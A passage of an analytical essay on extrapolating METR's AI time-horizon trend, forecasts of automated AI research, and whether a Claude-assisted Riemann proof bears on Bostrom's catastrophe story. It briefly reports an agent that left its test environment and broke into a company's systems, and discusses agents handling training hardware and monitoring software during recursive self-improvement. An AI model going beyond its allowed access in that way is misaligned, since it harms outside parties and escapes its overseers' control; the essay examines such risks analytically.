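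A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current horizon. At this rate, reaching it would take 2.6 doublings, or nine to ten months, which puts it around September 2027. A horizon of 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, is 37 times the current one and would take 5.2 doublings, or about 19 months, which puts it in June 2028. In January, one of METR's researchers still stood by an older extrapolation that put the one-month horizon in 2030, based on a doubling every six to seven months. METR (2026) published the researcher's notes on the limits of the method.

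The dates depend on the starting point and on the doubling time:

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months until 167 hours | Months until 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9 | 19 |
| 62 hours | 3.6 months | 5 | 14 |
| 12 hours | 3.6 months | 14 | 23 |
| 27 hours | 7 months | 18 | 36 |
| 3 hours | 3.6 months | 21 | 30 |

The rows for 62 and 12 hours allow for errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the November figure is equally uncertain, the dates shift by only about four months, because the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in that time. A change in the doubling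 time would shift the dates more.

The three-hour row is a rough stand-in for real research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them. The agents were good at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Even this row may be too optimistic. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons inside OpenAI are much shorter than the benchmark trend implies and are growing more slowly. At 80% success, he compares an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours with an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Requiring 80% success shortens both horizons, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

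Forecasters who study AI research expect AI to be able to work autonomously for long periods soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human team and no AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI gives a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision. OpenAI believes it already has a "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days.

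The table isn't precise enough to predict the month, but AI seems likely to become capable of projects worth half a year of human work in 2028 or 2029, if the tasks have checkable answers and the trend holds even roughly.

### Why the extrapolation may fail for mathematics

A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a one-month horizon might finish a month of human work in a day or two, in a single bounded run. Longer horizons could therefore reduce the need for long-running systems.

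The measure also depends on how long people take, which nobody knows for an open problem. METR's researcher wrote in January that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. But Claude refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with 14 million tokens after experts had failed to do so for years, which suggests that a software horizon can greatly understate what a model can do on some mathematical problems. A task's length in this sense depends on its serial depth, so the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release don't add up to one long task. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could divide them among themselves.

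A 50% success rate is a modest standard for a program with many stages. Suppose a proof needs ten successive stages, each with a 50% chance of success. An agent that gets one try at each stage will complete all ten about once in 1,000 programs. If Lean catches every failure and the agent can retry the failed stage, it will need about 20 attempts on average across all ten stages, which is easily manageable.

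Retrying doesn't always help, though. Of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a third of stages were impossible for an agent, it would have less than a 2% chance of being able to complete every stage of a ten-stage program, however many times it retried. It would have to find a way around the impossible stages, as mathematicians do, and Lean can't show which way is promising.

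Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete may also get harder. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Another tenfold increase from 27 hours could be harder or easier than the last one. There is little data on tasks that long, and METR's researcher called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Most human projects of that length involve other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained.

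Judgment is probably the biggest obstacle. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on proofs by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts one, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Alpöge's choice of setting for the Riemann proof was a judgment of this kind. The employee standard that the research group Epoch AI applied to real work from its own office is similarly hard to meet. None of the six models tested did so, including the two strongest, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

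Past forecasts are a reason for caution about predicting either faster or slower progress. In January, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest software horizon at the end of 2026. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in March Cotra (2026) wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's figure of 27 hours was close to the original forecast, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

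### What the Riemann proof warns of

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky added that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90%, so the stockpile couldn't be used in a weapon yet, but the same production line might reach that level. He is worried about what developers can do next with the training methods, not about anything Claude did while working on the proof.

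Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, takes this possibility seriously but also suggests that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. AI systems could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks like planning a wedding.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026) argues that the proof depended on extensive human guidance and on resources that few other fields have. Mathlib contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years, and medicine and business have no equivalent of Lean to check each step. Marcus therefore doubts that the method will transfer to other fields.

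Marcus and Yudkowsky both think that automatic checking explains much of the success, so their disagreement is largely about how much else can be checked. Epoch AI found in June that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can verify answers automatically. This supports Marcus's point about contracts and tax returns, but it is less reassuring about AI research, much of which is programming and mathematics.

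Only part of AI research can be checked automatically. A program can measure whether a change makes training faster or a model more accurate, but it can't easily measure whether a new line of research is worth a year's work. The evidence so far suggests that the checkable part is enough for AI to speed up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also found that AI probably caused most of the increase. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't fully assess the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

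Human guidance matters to a different part of the warning. If Alpöge's choices made up most of the discovery, the proof is weaker evidence about what Claude's training has produced, and no evidence that an AI system can run a research program on a problem this deep. But the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved without human input after the problem was posed, so not every famous result needs guidance. A person who guides a model today may also be showing its developers what to train the next one to do.

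A months-long autonomous program would also be more likely to bring back the conditions of Bostrom's story if it worked on AI than if it worked on number theory. Improving the next model is a goal with no final answer, unlike settling the Riemann hypothesis. More computing nearly always helps, and an agent doing this work would have a legitimate reason to handle training hardware, accounts and perhaps the software that monitors other agents.

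### Does survival count against the story?

The Riemann hypothesis has a proof and the solar system is intact. How strongly this counts against the catastrophe story depends on whether the conditions in the story were present. Under the heading "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You", Mowshowitz rejects the conclusion that the story was wrong.

Suppose one person believes that a machine meeting all four conditions would cause a catastrophe half the time, and another believes it would do so 1% of the time. Both think there was a 1% chance that the conditions held during the work on the proof, and that there was no danger otherwise. The pessimist would then have put the chance of no catastrophe at 99.5%, and the optimist at 99.99%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should, after seeing no catastrophe, put the chance that the optimist is right at 50.1%. If all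 four conditions had certainly held, the same outcome would have raised that chance to 66%.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a canary in a coal mine leads to the same conclusion. Miners carried canaries because gas affected the birds before it affected people. A warning sign is meant to come before the harm, so the absence of harm when it appears doesn't show that the warning was false. The warning might still be false if mathematical ability turns out to be a poor guide to dangerous abilities, as Williams suggests it could.

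The proof counts against the longer argument that connected difficulty to danger. A mathematician and a model settled a very deep problem together, without any known attempt by the model to acquire resources, so the problem's difficulty did not create the conditions of the catastrophe story. This case does not test Bostrom's claim about what a machine would do if its goal were unbounded and nobody could stop it.

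The summer's incidents test that claim a little better, because the agents had real access to other people's systems. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent in the Hugging Face case had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He was responding to the more alarming headlines, and he is right that nothing in the case requires malice or rebellion, but the same is true of Bostrom's machine, which also does what someone asked. As one would expect from the story, the agent's limited goal didn't keep it within its test environment, although a break-in at one company is very far from the story's ending.
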